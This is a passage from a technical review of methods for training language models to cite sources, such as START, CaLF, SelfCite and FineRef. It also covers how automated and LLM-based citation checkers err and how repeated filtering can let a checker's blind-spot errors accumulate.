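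| Warm-up | 39.2 | 23.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 61.2 | 9.5 |
| Round 1 | 42.2 | 72.0 | 11.3 | 48.9 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| Round 2 | 42.9 | 78.5 | 10.0 | 65.3 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 58.2 |

After the warm-up, the model cited worse than it had with a prompt on all three test sets, even though the checker had approved 92.3% of the training statements. Huang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone can't easily teach a model to combine several sources. The artificial data may also have contributed. The model wrote each answer before the documents existed, so the answer was already probable without them, and reading them closely would have helped the model little.

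The warmed-up model used its passages to some extent. Its ASQA answers contained 39.2% of the expected facts, compared with 25.0% when the base model answered from memory, but it often attached the wrong citation. When the team trained the model for up to ten passes over the artificial examples, citation scores rose slowly and never reached those of a model that had completed one round of self-improvement.

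The first round brought the largest gains, raising citation F1 by 37 to 49 points. It was also the first time the model trained on answers it had written after being given the documents. Those documents were still invented, so START improved on real passages from Wikipedia and the web without training on any.

By the third round, the gains had almost stopped on ASQA and ELI5. On ELI5, citation recall fell from 65.6% to 62.4%, while precision rose from 65.1% to 69.1%. Only StrategyQA still improved by more than two points.

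Huang and colleagues report that START improved citation quality by an average of 25.13% over the best competing trained models, one of which was trained on human-labelled answers. This is the mean of relative gains of 8.0% on ASQA (5.9 points of citation F1), 20.4% on ELI5 (11.1 points) and 47.0% on StrategyQA (18.6 points). They also report correctness gains of at least 9.1% on ASQA and 7.2% on StrategyQA. These gains exclude two other models in the same comparison, which the team trained on cited answers from the stronger Llama-3-70B and Mixtral. The model trained on Llama-3-70B's answers scored 70.8% on StrategyQA, slightly above START's final 69.6%.

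### What got worse

Correctness on ELI5 fell at every step, from 13.4% with a prompt to 11.9% after the warm-up and 9.6% after the third round. The drop between the warm-up and the third round is about 70 of the test's 3,000 key claims. StrategyQA accuracy rose sharply in the first round and then fell from 73.4% to 69.6%. That decline is about 19 of the 490 test questions, few enough that chance could explain some of it.

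Huang and colleagues call the ELI5 loss slight and don't explain it. One possible cause is how START measures coverage. CaLF and ALCE compare an answer with facts it ought to contain, whereas START compares it with what Llama-2-13B recalled, so a response can score well without answering the question. Another possible cause is that START's artificial documents always contain the answer, because the model wrote them for that purpose. ELI5's real passages often don't, and a model that has learned to stay close to its documents will then give a well-cited answer of little use. CaLF's human raters found the same problem on ELI5.

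Aly and colleagues saw no comparable decline in their training loop. On ASQA, CaLF's answers became more fluent across the rounds and included a larger share of the expected facts with support from the passages. CaLF used real passages, and its filter rejected answers that left out too many of the listed facts.

### Leaving out the warm-up or the preference pairs

Huang and colleagues reran all three rounds of START, once without the warm-up and once without DPO, to see which parts mattered. The table shows the results after the third round, in percent.

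| | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation F1 | ELI5, correctness | ELI5, citation F1 | StrategyQA, correctness | StrategyQA, citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.2 | 80.0 | 9.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 58.2 |
| No warm-up | 28.6 | 62.4 | 6.4 | 42.2 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| No preference pairs | 40.7 | 57.0 | 11.9 | 25.7 | 67.8 | 32.4 |

Without the warm-up, citation F1 on ASQA rose from 34.4% after the first round to 62.4% after the third, while correctness fell from 35.7% to 28.6%. On ELI5, citation F1 rose from 14.4% to 42.2% and correctness fell from 12.1% to 6.4%. A developer who tracked only the citation scores would have missed the drop in correctness. On StrategyQA, where correctness depends only on the yes or no at the start of the answer, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.4%.

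Huang and colleagues added the warm-up to keep the model from stagnating. Without it, the model's citations kept improving, but its answers lost content. A plausible reason is that the few answers from a weak model that pass a strict filter are unusual, such as short answers or sentences that stay very close to one document. Training on them would then make the next batch even narrower. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues don't describe the answers that passed.

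Leaving out the preference pairs hurt citations more. After three rounds without them, the model's citation F1 on ASQA was 57.0%, lower than the full method reached after one. The team's distilled models, which trained on the same questions and documents but also without DPO, scored a similar 56.9% with Llama-3-70B as the teacher and 64.2% with Mixtral. START's lead over them therefore probably comes more from the preference stage than from training on its own answers. Adding DPO to the distilled models would settle this, but the team didn't run that test.

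On ELI5, the pairs raised citation F1 by 40 points but lowered correctness from 11.9% to 9.6%. Some of the pairs marked incomplete answers as worse, which was supposed to prevent this loss of content.

### Why a filter that accepts nearly everything teaches little

The pass rate is the share of sampled answers that the filter accepts. Huang and colleagues measured it at the start of each round, before the model trained on the accepted answers.

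| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With warm-up | 42.5% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| Without warm-up | 3.24% | 41.2% | 83.8% |

A filter changes a model only through what it removes. If the model gives an answer y the probability P(y), and the filter accepts a share p of all answers, then the accepted answers follow the distribution

P(y | accepted) = P(y) ÷ p

A model that learned this distribution perfectly would make every acceptable answer 1/p times as probable as before. In START's first round, 1/p is about 2.4, so acceptable answers could become more than twice as probable. It falls to 1.11 in the second round and 1.04 in the third, and by then the model is training on answers it would have written anyway.

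A low pass rate has the opposite problem, because it leaves the model few examples to learn from. At 3.24%, acceptable answers could become 31 times as probable, but only about one answer in 31 passes the filter. In practice, the most useful filter is one that the model passes some of the time. START also keeps only the highest-ranked accepted answers, which adds some selection in later rounds, but that ranking depends on coverage and the robustness ratio, and no longer on citations.

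High pass rates also leave the preference stage short of training pairs, because when almost every answer has full support, there are few poorly supported ones to use as the worse answer.

START still made many citation mistakes, even though 95.9% of its answers passed the filter as fully supported. Those answers were based on invented documents, which were too easy to expose the mistakes. On real passages after the third round, the checker found support for only 76.2% of sentences on ASQA, 62.4% on ELI5 and 60.0% on StrategyQA. Harder documents, such as real search results, would probably have kept the filter useful for longer. A rising pass rate can also mean that the model has learned what the checker tends to accept, in which case further rounds may spread the checker's errors.

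The warm-up seems to do more than give the model a head start. Without it, the pass rate at the start of the second round was 41.2%, close to the warmed-up model's 42.5% one round earlier. But after training on the accepted answers, the model without a warm-up reached a citation F1 of only 54.6% on ASQA, compared with 72.0% for the warmed-up model. Models with similar pass rates can produce accepted answers of quite different quality.

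The team compared training on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 questions. More questions improved the citations, but after three rounds the model trained on 1,000 came fairly close to the result with the full set. Correctness stayed stable as the number of questions grew.

### What human raters found

Two annotators with at least a bachelor's degree rated 150 answers from five systems, ten per system on each of the three test sets. They judged whether the cited documents supported each statement and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and comprehensiveness.

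| System | Fully supported | Partially supported | Unsupported | Correctness | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 76.2% | 18.3% | 5.5% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 68.5% | 22.1% | 9.4% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 58.4% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Student of Llama-3-70B | 54.6% | 32.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Self-RAG | 45.7% | 27.5% | 26.8% | 2.4 | 2.1 |

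START came first for support and comprehensiveness. Its lead over the other trained models is large, but its lead over ChatGPT is uncertain because each system has only 30 answers, or at most about 150 statements if answers run to five statements each. With 150 statements per system, the margin of error on the 7.7-point difference in full support is about ten points either way, and wider if the statements in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed or whether they knew which system had written each answer.

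Averaged over the three test sets, the TRUE checker rated 66.2% of START's sentences as fully supported, ten percentage points fewer than the annotators did. This sample therefore shows no sign that START had learned to write sentences that the checker would accept but people would find unsupported, although a rare kind of error could easily be absent from 30 answers.

The high rating for comprehensiveness fits poorly with the fall in ELI5 correctness. The automatic measure checks for only three claims, and a good answer may make other points instead, so the measure may exaggerate the loss. The annotators rated only one version of START, so their ratings can't show whether answers got worse between rounds.

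### Changing the citations and leaving the text alone

*SelfCite*, from Meta and MIT, also trains a model over several rounds, but the model's own probabilities replace the checker. To score a citation, the system measures how probable a statement is when the model sees only the cited sentences, and how probable it is when the model sees everything else:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)

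If a statement depends on sentence 12 of a report, it should stay probable when the model is given only sentence 12 and become improbable when sentence 12 is missing. START's robustness ratio uses the same kind of comparison, but here a higher value is always better.

The starting model was LongCite-8B. Ten citations were sampled for each statement, and the one with the highest reward replaced the original. The old and new answers then formed a training pair. On LongBench-Cite, one round of training on 2,000 questions raised citation F1 from 73.8% to 77.9%. Three rounds, each with 2,000 new questions, brought further gains, though the first round produced the largest gain.

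Adding more examples to a single round, by contrast, eventually made the citations worse. On HotpotQA, one part of the benchmark, a single round with 2,000 examples raised citation F1 from 64.1% to 71.5%. With 8,000 examples, F1 was only 64.4%, and the average citation had grown from 84 tokens to 195. The team attributes this to the model drifting away from the answers in the training data as training goes on, and then picking up accidental features of the pairs.

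Citation length was one of those features. The citations with the highest reward tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text without choosing it better. When the team trained on the unadjusted pairs, precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. They then added random nearby sentences to the worse citation in each pair until the lengths matched, and precision rose to 82.3%. START's pairs may contain similar accidental differences, such as in answer length, but Huang and colleagues don't report on them.

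SelfCite's training barely changed answer correctness, which went from 69.6% to 69.8%. The two answers in each training pair contain the same statements and differ only in their citations, so the training doesn't reward the model for saying less. START's paired answers also differ in their text, which could explain why its answers lost content on ELI5 while SelfCite's did not, although the two used different benchmarks and base models.

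*Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025) goes further by having the model judge its own text. In each round, the model from the previous round writes answer sentences and scores how faithful they are to the passages. The new model then learns to write the better sentences and to tell them from worse ones. The method needs no outside checker, but errors in the model's judgement enter the training data for the next model, which then becomes the judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of such loops, calls it an open question whether training a verifier on its own output removes this circularity or only moves it. It adds that a loop can get worse even when its reward is sound, because of how the optimization behaves.

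### Learning from repaired mistakes

Most of the answers START accepted in later rounds were ones the model already wrote well. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only examples in which the model repairs a mistake. The model writes a cited answer, labels each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant (the passage supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the question), and then writes a corrected answer. An example enters the training set only if the corrected answer passes a threshold for both citation quality and correctness, and beats the first attempt on both.

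AlignScore judges support, as in CaLF, and a separate model judges relevance to the question. Their labels replace the model's own before an example enters the training set. In a check on 400 ASQA questions, two people agreed with more than 90% of the judges' labels. Training starts with one pass over examples that GPT-4o helped correct, followed by three passes in which the model adds accepted examples of its own. A final reinforcement learning stage rewards the model for each good output.

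With MistralOrca-7B, FineRef reached a citation F1 of 84.9% on ASQA and 76.3% on ELI5, compared with 81.5% and 73.1% for CaLF. Its correctness was also higher, at 43.1% compared with 41.7% on ASQA and 21.4% compared with 18.4% on ELI5. TRUE, which was not used in training, scored the citations. Removing the model's own examples from training lowered citation F1 on ASQA by 3.7 points and correctness by 2.3 points, so training on its own output helped.

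The filter for correctness needs reference answers, which START does not. The model also writes every answer twice when in use, which takes more computation. FineRef's first attempts on ASQA had a citation F1 of 77.4%, lower than CaLF's single answers, and the second attempts made up the difference. The first attempts may have scored lower because the training examples include flawed first attempts as text for the model to learn. Peng and colleagues don't test whether leaving these out of the loss would help.

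### From rounds to continuous rewards

Reinforcement learning turns the rounds into a continuous process. The model writes a batch of answers, receives a reward for each, and updates its parameters before writing the next batch. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write long research reports this way, with citation quality as part of the reward. A language model splits the report into claims and judges each one. A claim gets 1 point if its cited sources fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, so introductory sentences are not penalized. Precision depends on whether a claim's sources, taken together, are relevant to it. A useless source cited next to a good one could therefore go unnoticed, whereas ALCE tests each citation separately.

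*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model without a judge. The model must find the paper that a passage of scientific writing originally cited, so the reward can depend on whether it selected that paper. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gets up to five actions to search and read, and makes eight attempts at each of 350 training passages. The method works only where the original citation is on record, and the model earns nothing for choosing another paper that fits the passage equally well.

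Like START, continuous training begins with few good examples. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to report whether a piece of outside information had influenced an answer, which it checked by having each model answer again without that information. Reinforcement learning failed because the outside information had made no difference in about 79% of the answers, so a model that never reported any influence earned most of the reward. When there was an influence, the model reported it only 2% to 5% of the time throughout training, about as often as before. Only 3.24% of answers from START's model without a warm-up passed, but the model still improved when trained on them.

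Gains can also shrink after two or three rounds in tasks other than citation. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, using preference pairs made from its own filtered output. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, after which results levelled off or got worse. The team attributes this to saturation, meaning that once the model has learned the common ways to improve a proof, later rounds supply fewer new ones and more noise. One of the team's three measures of proof quality peaked in the second round and the other two in the third, so the team chose a version of the model separately for each measure. START's results would allow the same choice, since on StrategyQA the first-round version answers best and the third-round version cites best.

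## Which citation errors do automated checkers miss?

Each round of START trains on answers that the TRUE checker has accepted, so any kind of error that the checker regularly accepts can stay in the training data. A checker makes a false acceptance when it counts an unsupported sentence as supported, and a false rejection when it counts a supported sentence as unsupported. False rejections cause a pipeline to throw away good examples or a test to score a good system too low. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error.

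### How an entailment checker is built

The TRUE checker, a fine-tuned version of T5, outputs "1" if a premise entails a hypothesis and "0" if it doesn't. A program can use this output directly, as ALCE does, or compare the probability of "1" with a chosen threshold, as AGREE does.

The version of the checker used in ALCE was trained on six datasets. For SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither. FEVER and VitaminC contain claims to check against Wikipedia, and many VitaminC pairs differ in one edited detail. SciTail draws on science exam questions, and PAWS pairs sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

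These labels have no category for partial support. A source that contradicts a sentence and one that never mentions its subject both get "0". Most of the premises are also short, whereas a sentence in ALCE can cite three 100-word passages.

### Partial support, combined support and qualifiers

An automated checker that can only accept or reject a whole sentence cannot record partial support. For example, a sentence may claim that Benjamin Franklin signed the Treaty of Paris in September 1783 and cite a passage that gives the date but not the signatories. If the checker accepts the sentence, it passes the claim about Franklin without evidence, and if it rejects the sentence, it gives the citation no credit for supporting the date. Gao and colleagues let their annotators choose partial support when judging citation precision, and report that the checker scores precision lower than people do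 because it lacks that option. Ye and colleagues note the same weakness in their paper on AGREE, as do Huang and colleagues in theirs on START.

Some sentences are fully supported only by two passages together. For example, the claim that France recognised the United States five years before Britain needs a passage for each date. AGREE scores passages one at a time, so it can reject such a sentence. ALCE joins the cited passages into one premise, which gives the checker both dates, though the checker must still compare them.

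*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) found signs of this problem on ASQA, where answers often combine several passages. For each answer sentence, an entailment model ranked the passages supplied with the question and five similar-looking passages from other questions. It put one of the right passages first 58.5% of the time, compared with 78.6% for word overlap and 93.8% for a model that compares overall meaning. The test measured only ranking, so it doesn't show that the other two methods are better at judging whether a passage supports a sentence.

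A single word can also decide whether a source supports a claim. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a language model acting as judge marked a source as relevant but the claim as unsupported, because of a mismatch between "finite" and "infinite". Word overlap does not help in such cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that in SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, refuting passages shared almost as much vocabulary with a claim as supporting ones did. AttrScore, a checker with 3 billion parameters, gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and refuting ones 0.50, but many refuting passages still scored high enough to pass.

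### Long passages, specialist text and uncited sentences

AttributionBench combines human judgements from four datasets on whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in an answer. Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 of its examples and on two other datasets. The table gives the AUROC of four of these scorers. AUROC is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

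| Dataset | BERTScore | General entailment model | Entailment model trained on FEVER | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers, long evidence) | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
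| VitaminC (edited claims) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning and was not trained on entailment. MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents. The first four datasets make up AttributionBench, and no scorer was close to the best on all of them.

The general entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but no better than guessing on LFQA, where the evidence runs to about 320 words. A passage of that length may support a sentence in only one place. Doubling the model's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens didn't help, so the cause isn't simply that the model read too little. The same model did well on HAGRID, which has long answers but short quoted evidence, so long answers aren't the cause either. MiniCheck, which reads up to 2,048 tokens, didn't have this drop in accuracy. Evidence length is probably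 part of the explanation, but large differences between datasets remained when Ding and colleagues compared evidence of similar length.

Goo and colleagues found that cutting passages off after a fixed length before giving them to a checker made the apparent share of unsupported citations several times higher. They instead moved a window across the full passage, so that support anywhere in it would count.

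All eight scorers had difficulty with specialist text. None exceeded 0.62 on ExpertQA, and AlignScore, which CaLF and FineRef use to filter their data, reached only 0.60. Specialist citations often point to a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't make the claim. In one of Goo and colleagues' examples, an answer claimed that unsupervised fine-tuning may need further supervised or reinforcement-learning alignment to work best, but the cited passage compared fine-tuning with retrieval and didn't make that claim. AttrScore caught this error, but a reader from outside the field could easily miss it.

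Citation recall scores every uncited sentence 0, even one that needs no source, such as "I'm happy to help". Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost all the sentences in their models' answers did need citations. The rule has more effect on StrategyQA, where answers open with yes or no. If a scorer counts "No." as a sentence, a five-sentence answer gets a recall of 80% even when the other four sentences are cited perfectly. DR Tulu and LongCite avoid this by having a language model decide which sentences need a citation.

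### How often the TRUE checker disagrees with people

Ding and colleagues didn't test the TRUE checker, so the ALCE study by Gao and colleagues remains the main evidence on how well it judges citations. In that study, people rated answers from two ChatGPT systems and from Vicuna-13B, an open model, on ASQA and ELI5. The checker's judgements matched the human ratings 85.1% of the time for citation recall but only 77.6% of the time for precision.

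Agreement by chance can be high when most sentences have the same label, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The published averages allow a rough split of the checker's recall errors into false acceptances and false rejections. Averaged over the three systems and two test sets, people classified 54.9% of sentences as supported and the checker classified 56.5% as supported. False acceptances therefore exceed false rejections by 1.6 percentage points, and the two add up to the 14.9% of sentences on which the checker and people disagreed. The checker thus falsely accepted 8.2% of all sentences and falsely rejected 6.7%, which is about 18% of the unsupported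 sentences and about 12% of the supported ones. This assumes that the six sets of answers carry equal weight, but the same assumption gives a chance agreement of 0.506 and a kappa of (0.851 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506) = 0.70, which matches the reported value.

The two kinds of error almost cancel out in an average. For ChatGPT on ASQA, citation recall was 74.7% when people measured it and 75.3% when the checker did. A benchmark that ranks systems needs only accurate averages, but a filter acts on each answer separately, so the errors don't cancel. *TRUE* tested its metrics example by example because earlier evaluations had mostly reported how well a metric's averages for whole systems tracked human ratings, which left its accuracy on a single text unclear.

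### Strict and lenient checkers

Goo and colleagues measured both kinds of error for five checkers on 208 SciFact claims.

| Checker | False rejections (share of supported claims) | False acceptances (share of unsupported claims) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems | 70% | 4% |
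| DeBERTa entailment model | 75% | 3% |

The differences come largely from where each checker sets its threshold. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa had AUROCs of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90, so they were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. A developer who wants fewer false acceptances can raise a lenient checker's threshold, but it will then reject more valid citations. AGREE did this by using a citation threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

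The team then ran all five checkers on the same cited answers to scientific questions, written by four open models. The most lenient checker, AttrScore, found about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest found as many as 18%. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to false rejections. The SciFact error rates can't apply directly to these answers, though, because error rates depend on the text as well as on the checker. A checker that rejects 75% of supported claims would have flagged far more than 18% of the citations unless most of them were unsupported, in which case AttrScore would have flagged far more than 3%.

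On a sample of 300 cited sentences, the checkers AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o mostly agreed on which citations were supported. But when one checker flagged a citation as unsupported, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. A paper's percentage of unsupported citations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it.

A checker can also look more accurate than it is if the unsupported examples in a test are too easy to detect. At a threshold set by Goo and colleagues, AttrScore caught 90% of the wrong citations that pointed to unrelated passages from the same paper. At the same threshold, it caught only 37% of the human-labelled unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is usually on the right topic. START's irrelevant documents, which the model wrote for other questions, are probably also easy to detect.

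### Language models as judges

Many recent studies replace the entailment checker with a general language model that is given instructions. When Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a scorer, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 across the AttributionBench datasets. It always beat chance, unlike the general entailment model on LFQA, but it wasn't the best scorer on every dataset. It also cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the examples.

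Two language models can agree with each other but differ from people. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 examples, their kappa was 0.83 with each other but about 0.47 with the human labels. Accuracy on AttributedQA was 93% for Opus 4.8 and 88% for GPT-5.4, but on ExpertQA it was 58% and 63%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, since specialist judgements are hard for people too.

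*L-MARS* (2025), a system for legal questions, had a similar problem. Two judge models from different companies, Gemini and Claude Haiku, reached a kappa of 0.68 on 57 claims, above the team's minimum of 0.55. But when people checked 65 claims without seeing the judges' verdicts, the result fell below the threshold the team had set in advance.

Other studies found closer agreement with people. In *FACTUM* (2026), which studied how to detect false citations from a model's internal signals, Llama-3.1-70B reached an average kappa of 0.68 with human assessors on 100 judgements, close to the assessors' kappa of 0.71 with each other. The judge answered narrow questions instead of giving an overall assessment, which may have helped. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the majority vote of three annotators on five classification tasks, with 200 samples each, and found kappas of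 0.79 to 0.88. These studies used different texts and asked different questions, so their results don't show which judge is best.

A more expensive judge may bring little benefit. On factual support, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no statistically clear difference between the models it compared, although their costs varied widely. Six language models drafted its reference labels, and a human reviewer then checked them all and settled every disagreement among the models. The reviewer could most easily have missed errors that all six shared.

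### Correct citations that the model did not use

An entailment checker cannot tell whether a model used the passage it cites. Suppose a model receives a passage stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, answers that the capital is Kampala, and cites the passage. The citation is correct, and every checker should accept it. But the model may have already known the answer and added the citation only because the passage was there. The checker compares only the answer and the passage, which are the same whether or not the model used the passage, so even a more accurate checker could not detect the difference.

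Researchers call a citation faithful if the model used the source to produce the statement. Faithfulness matters most when the model's memory is wrong or out of date. A model that answers from memory and then attaches the closest matching passage will cite well on familiar facts and badly on unfamiliar ones, so a test made of familiar facts will miss the problem.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a short document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same structure. The prompt instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how the model's preference between opening a citation and ending the sentence changed:

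effect = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the right document − preference with the unrelated document)

A value of 1 means that the copied part fully restores the citation, which no single part did. Many components contributed, and disrupting one in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the preference for citing.

The model's decision to cite depended largely on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. In the Uganda example, the model's first layer processes the name in the document, and later layers link it to the name in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. If the citation depended on where the answer came from, the values at the answer, "Kampala", should have been among the strongest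 influences, but they were not.

Van Dort and Heuss tested the components they had found by making the components' outputs 1.2 times as strong. This restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with little effect on its answers. On HotpotQA, where a question needs several documents, the same change raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

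These results show that a model can decide to cite without checking that it used the source, but not how often this happens. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't tell whether a particular answer came from the document or from memory. They studied one model, mostly with a single short document, and prompted it to cite instead of training it to do so.

Measurements of how often models ignore their sources are mostly indirect. The Self-RAG study's figure of 15% to 20% for other models counts only correct answers that appeared nowhere in the retrieved passages. It leaves out cases where the model knew the answer and a passage also contained it. The method in *Did the Model Use That?* could detect such cases, but the paper's figure of about 79% covers outside information in general, so it isn't a rate of unfaithful citations.

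The way some training data are made can produce citations to passages the model didn't use. START's warm-up answers were written before their documents, so the citations can't show where an answer came from. In AGREE, the model reads the passages before it answers, but the checker then cites whichever passage fits the answer best, which may not be the one the model used.

### When one checker selects and scores

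AGREE and START use the TRUE checker both to choose training data and to measure the results. Suppose two answers each have five sentences, four of them supported, and the checker wrongly accepts the fifth sentence in one of them. The filter chooses that answer, and the same checker then scores it at 100%. A person would score both at 80%, so the filter has raised the score without improving the citations.

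The rejection sampling experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the checker picked the best of four answers, shows how large this effect can be without any training. In the sample that people also graded, the checker measured a gain of 8.6 points on ASQA, while people measured 4.6. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Selecting answers with the checker therefore inflated the apparent gain by about four points on ASQA and just over one on ELI5.

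AGREE selects its training answers with a score that is essentially citation recall, which is also the main measure of its results. Ye and colleagues reported a gain of 19 points for text-bison on ASQA, far more than the inflation in ALCE, so most of the gain is probably real. But the inflation in ALCE came from choosing among four answers. Training could cause more, because a model trained on thousands of selected answers could learn a pattern that the checker wrongly accepts.

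START depends on the checker even more. Huang and colleagues used it to decide which answers were fully supported, to score the citations in the final tests and to measure correctness on ELI5. The ELI5 score fell, so reusing the checker didn't raise every result. They also had people rate the answers because they expected the checker to miss partial support. Those raters found more of START's sentences fully supported than the checker did.

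Using a different model for selection removes the direct link. The table compares six of the methods described so far.

| Method | Chooses training data with | Scores citations with | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE | TRUE | TRUE | None reported |
| START | TRUE | TRUE | Two people rated answers from five systems |
| FRONT | Llama-2-7B classifier trained on human judgements | TRUE | Four people checked the quotations |
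| CaLF | AlignScore | TRUE | Four people, some of them authors, rated the citations |
| FineRef | AlignScore and a relevance model | TRUE | Two people checked the training labels |
| LongCite | A minimum share of cited statements | GPT-4o | The team rated 150 answers |

Different checkers may still make the same mistakes. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more than with people, so a filter built on one would probably score too high when evaluated by the other. AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o flagged mostly different citations, so a checker of another type gives a more independent score. Similarly, using TRUE as the filter in CaLF's test inflated the TRUE score.

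In an independent evaluation, people would judge each sentence against its cited passages without knowing which system wrote it, and they could mark a sentence as partially supported. They would rate the model's output both before and after training, so that human ratings would measure the gain. The study would report how often the raters agreed. If it also used an automatic checker, it would compare the checker's judgments with the raters' on the same test set and report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

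CaLF comes closest among the six. It used a separate checker and had people rate both the trained model and a simpler baseline, though some of the raters were authors. LongCite's ratings also compare its trained models with a prompted one, but its own team did the rating. START's raters judged only its final version, so their ratings can't show how much the training rounds improved the citations.

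None of these evaluations tests whether a model used the passages it cited. SelfCite's reward could test this, because it compares the probability of a statement with and without the cited sentences and needs no checker. But using it to evaluate SelfCite would again mean scoring a model with the measure that selected its training data.

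## Does repeated filtering spread the checker's mistakes?

Filtering removes the errors a checker detects and keeps the ones it misses. If a model trains on what is left and the process repeats, the missed errors could make up a growing share of its answers. Whether that happens depends mainly on how often those errors pass the checker compared with correct answers. Several 2026 experiments trained models against imperfect checkers, but they used reinforcement learning and mostly studied tasks other than citation.

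### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are correct, meaning that the cited passages support them. The checker accepts 85% of these. Another 35% of the answers contain errors that the checker accepts only 10% of the time, and the remaining 5% contain blind-spot errors, which it always accepts. Assume also that after each round, the model's new answers have the same mix as the answers that passed.

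Out of 100 answers in the first round, the checker passes 51 correct answers, 3.5 catchable errors and 5 blind-spot errors. Of these 59.5 answers, 85.7% are correct and 8.4% are blind-spot errors. The table repeats this calculation for five rounds, in percent.

| | Correct | Catchable errors | Blind-spot errors | Pass rate of these answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 59.5 |
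| After round 1 | 85.7 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 81.8 |
| After round 2 | 89.0 | 0.7 | 10.3 | 86.0 |
| After round 3 | 88.0 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 86.7 |
| After round 4 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 87.1 |
| After round 5 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 87.4 |

The first round does far more good than harm because it removes most of the catchable errors. By the third round almost none are left, and the filter's main effect is to discard 15% of the correct answers. Blind-spot errors, which the filter never removes, then increase relative to correct answers. The pass rate rises steadily throughout, so it does not reveal this problem.

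### When blind-spot errors keep growing

The balance between the two kinds of answer follows a simple rule:

blind-spot errors ÷ correct answers, after n rounds = (5 ÷ 60) × (pass rate of blind-spot errors ÷ pass rate of correct answers)ⁿ

In the example, blind-spot errors pass at 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times the rate of correct answers, so the ratio of blind-spot errors to correct answers grows by about 18% every round. The errors would outnumber correct answers after 16 rounds.

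If the checker never rejected a correct answer, correct answers and blind-spot errors would both pass 100% of the time. The ratio would stay at 5 blind-spot errors for every 60 correct answers, so the blind-spot share would settle at 5 ÷ 65, or 7.7%. The same limit applies whenever the two pass rates are equal. If blind-spot errors passed only 80% of the time, their share would rise to 6.8% as the catchable errors disappeared, then fall to 5.8% by the fifth round. The share keeps growing only when blind-spot errors pass more often than correct answers.

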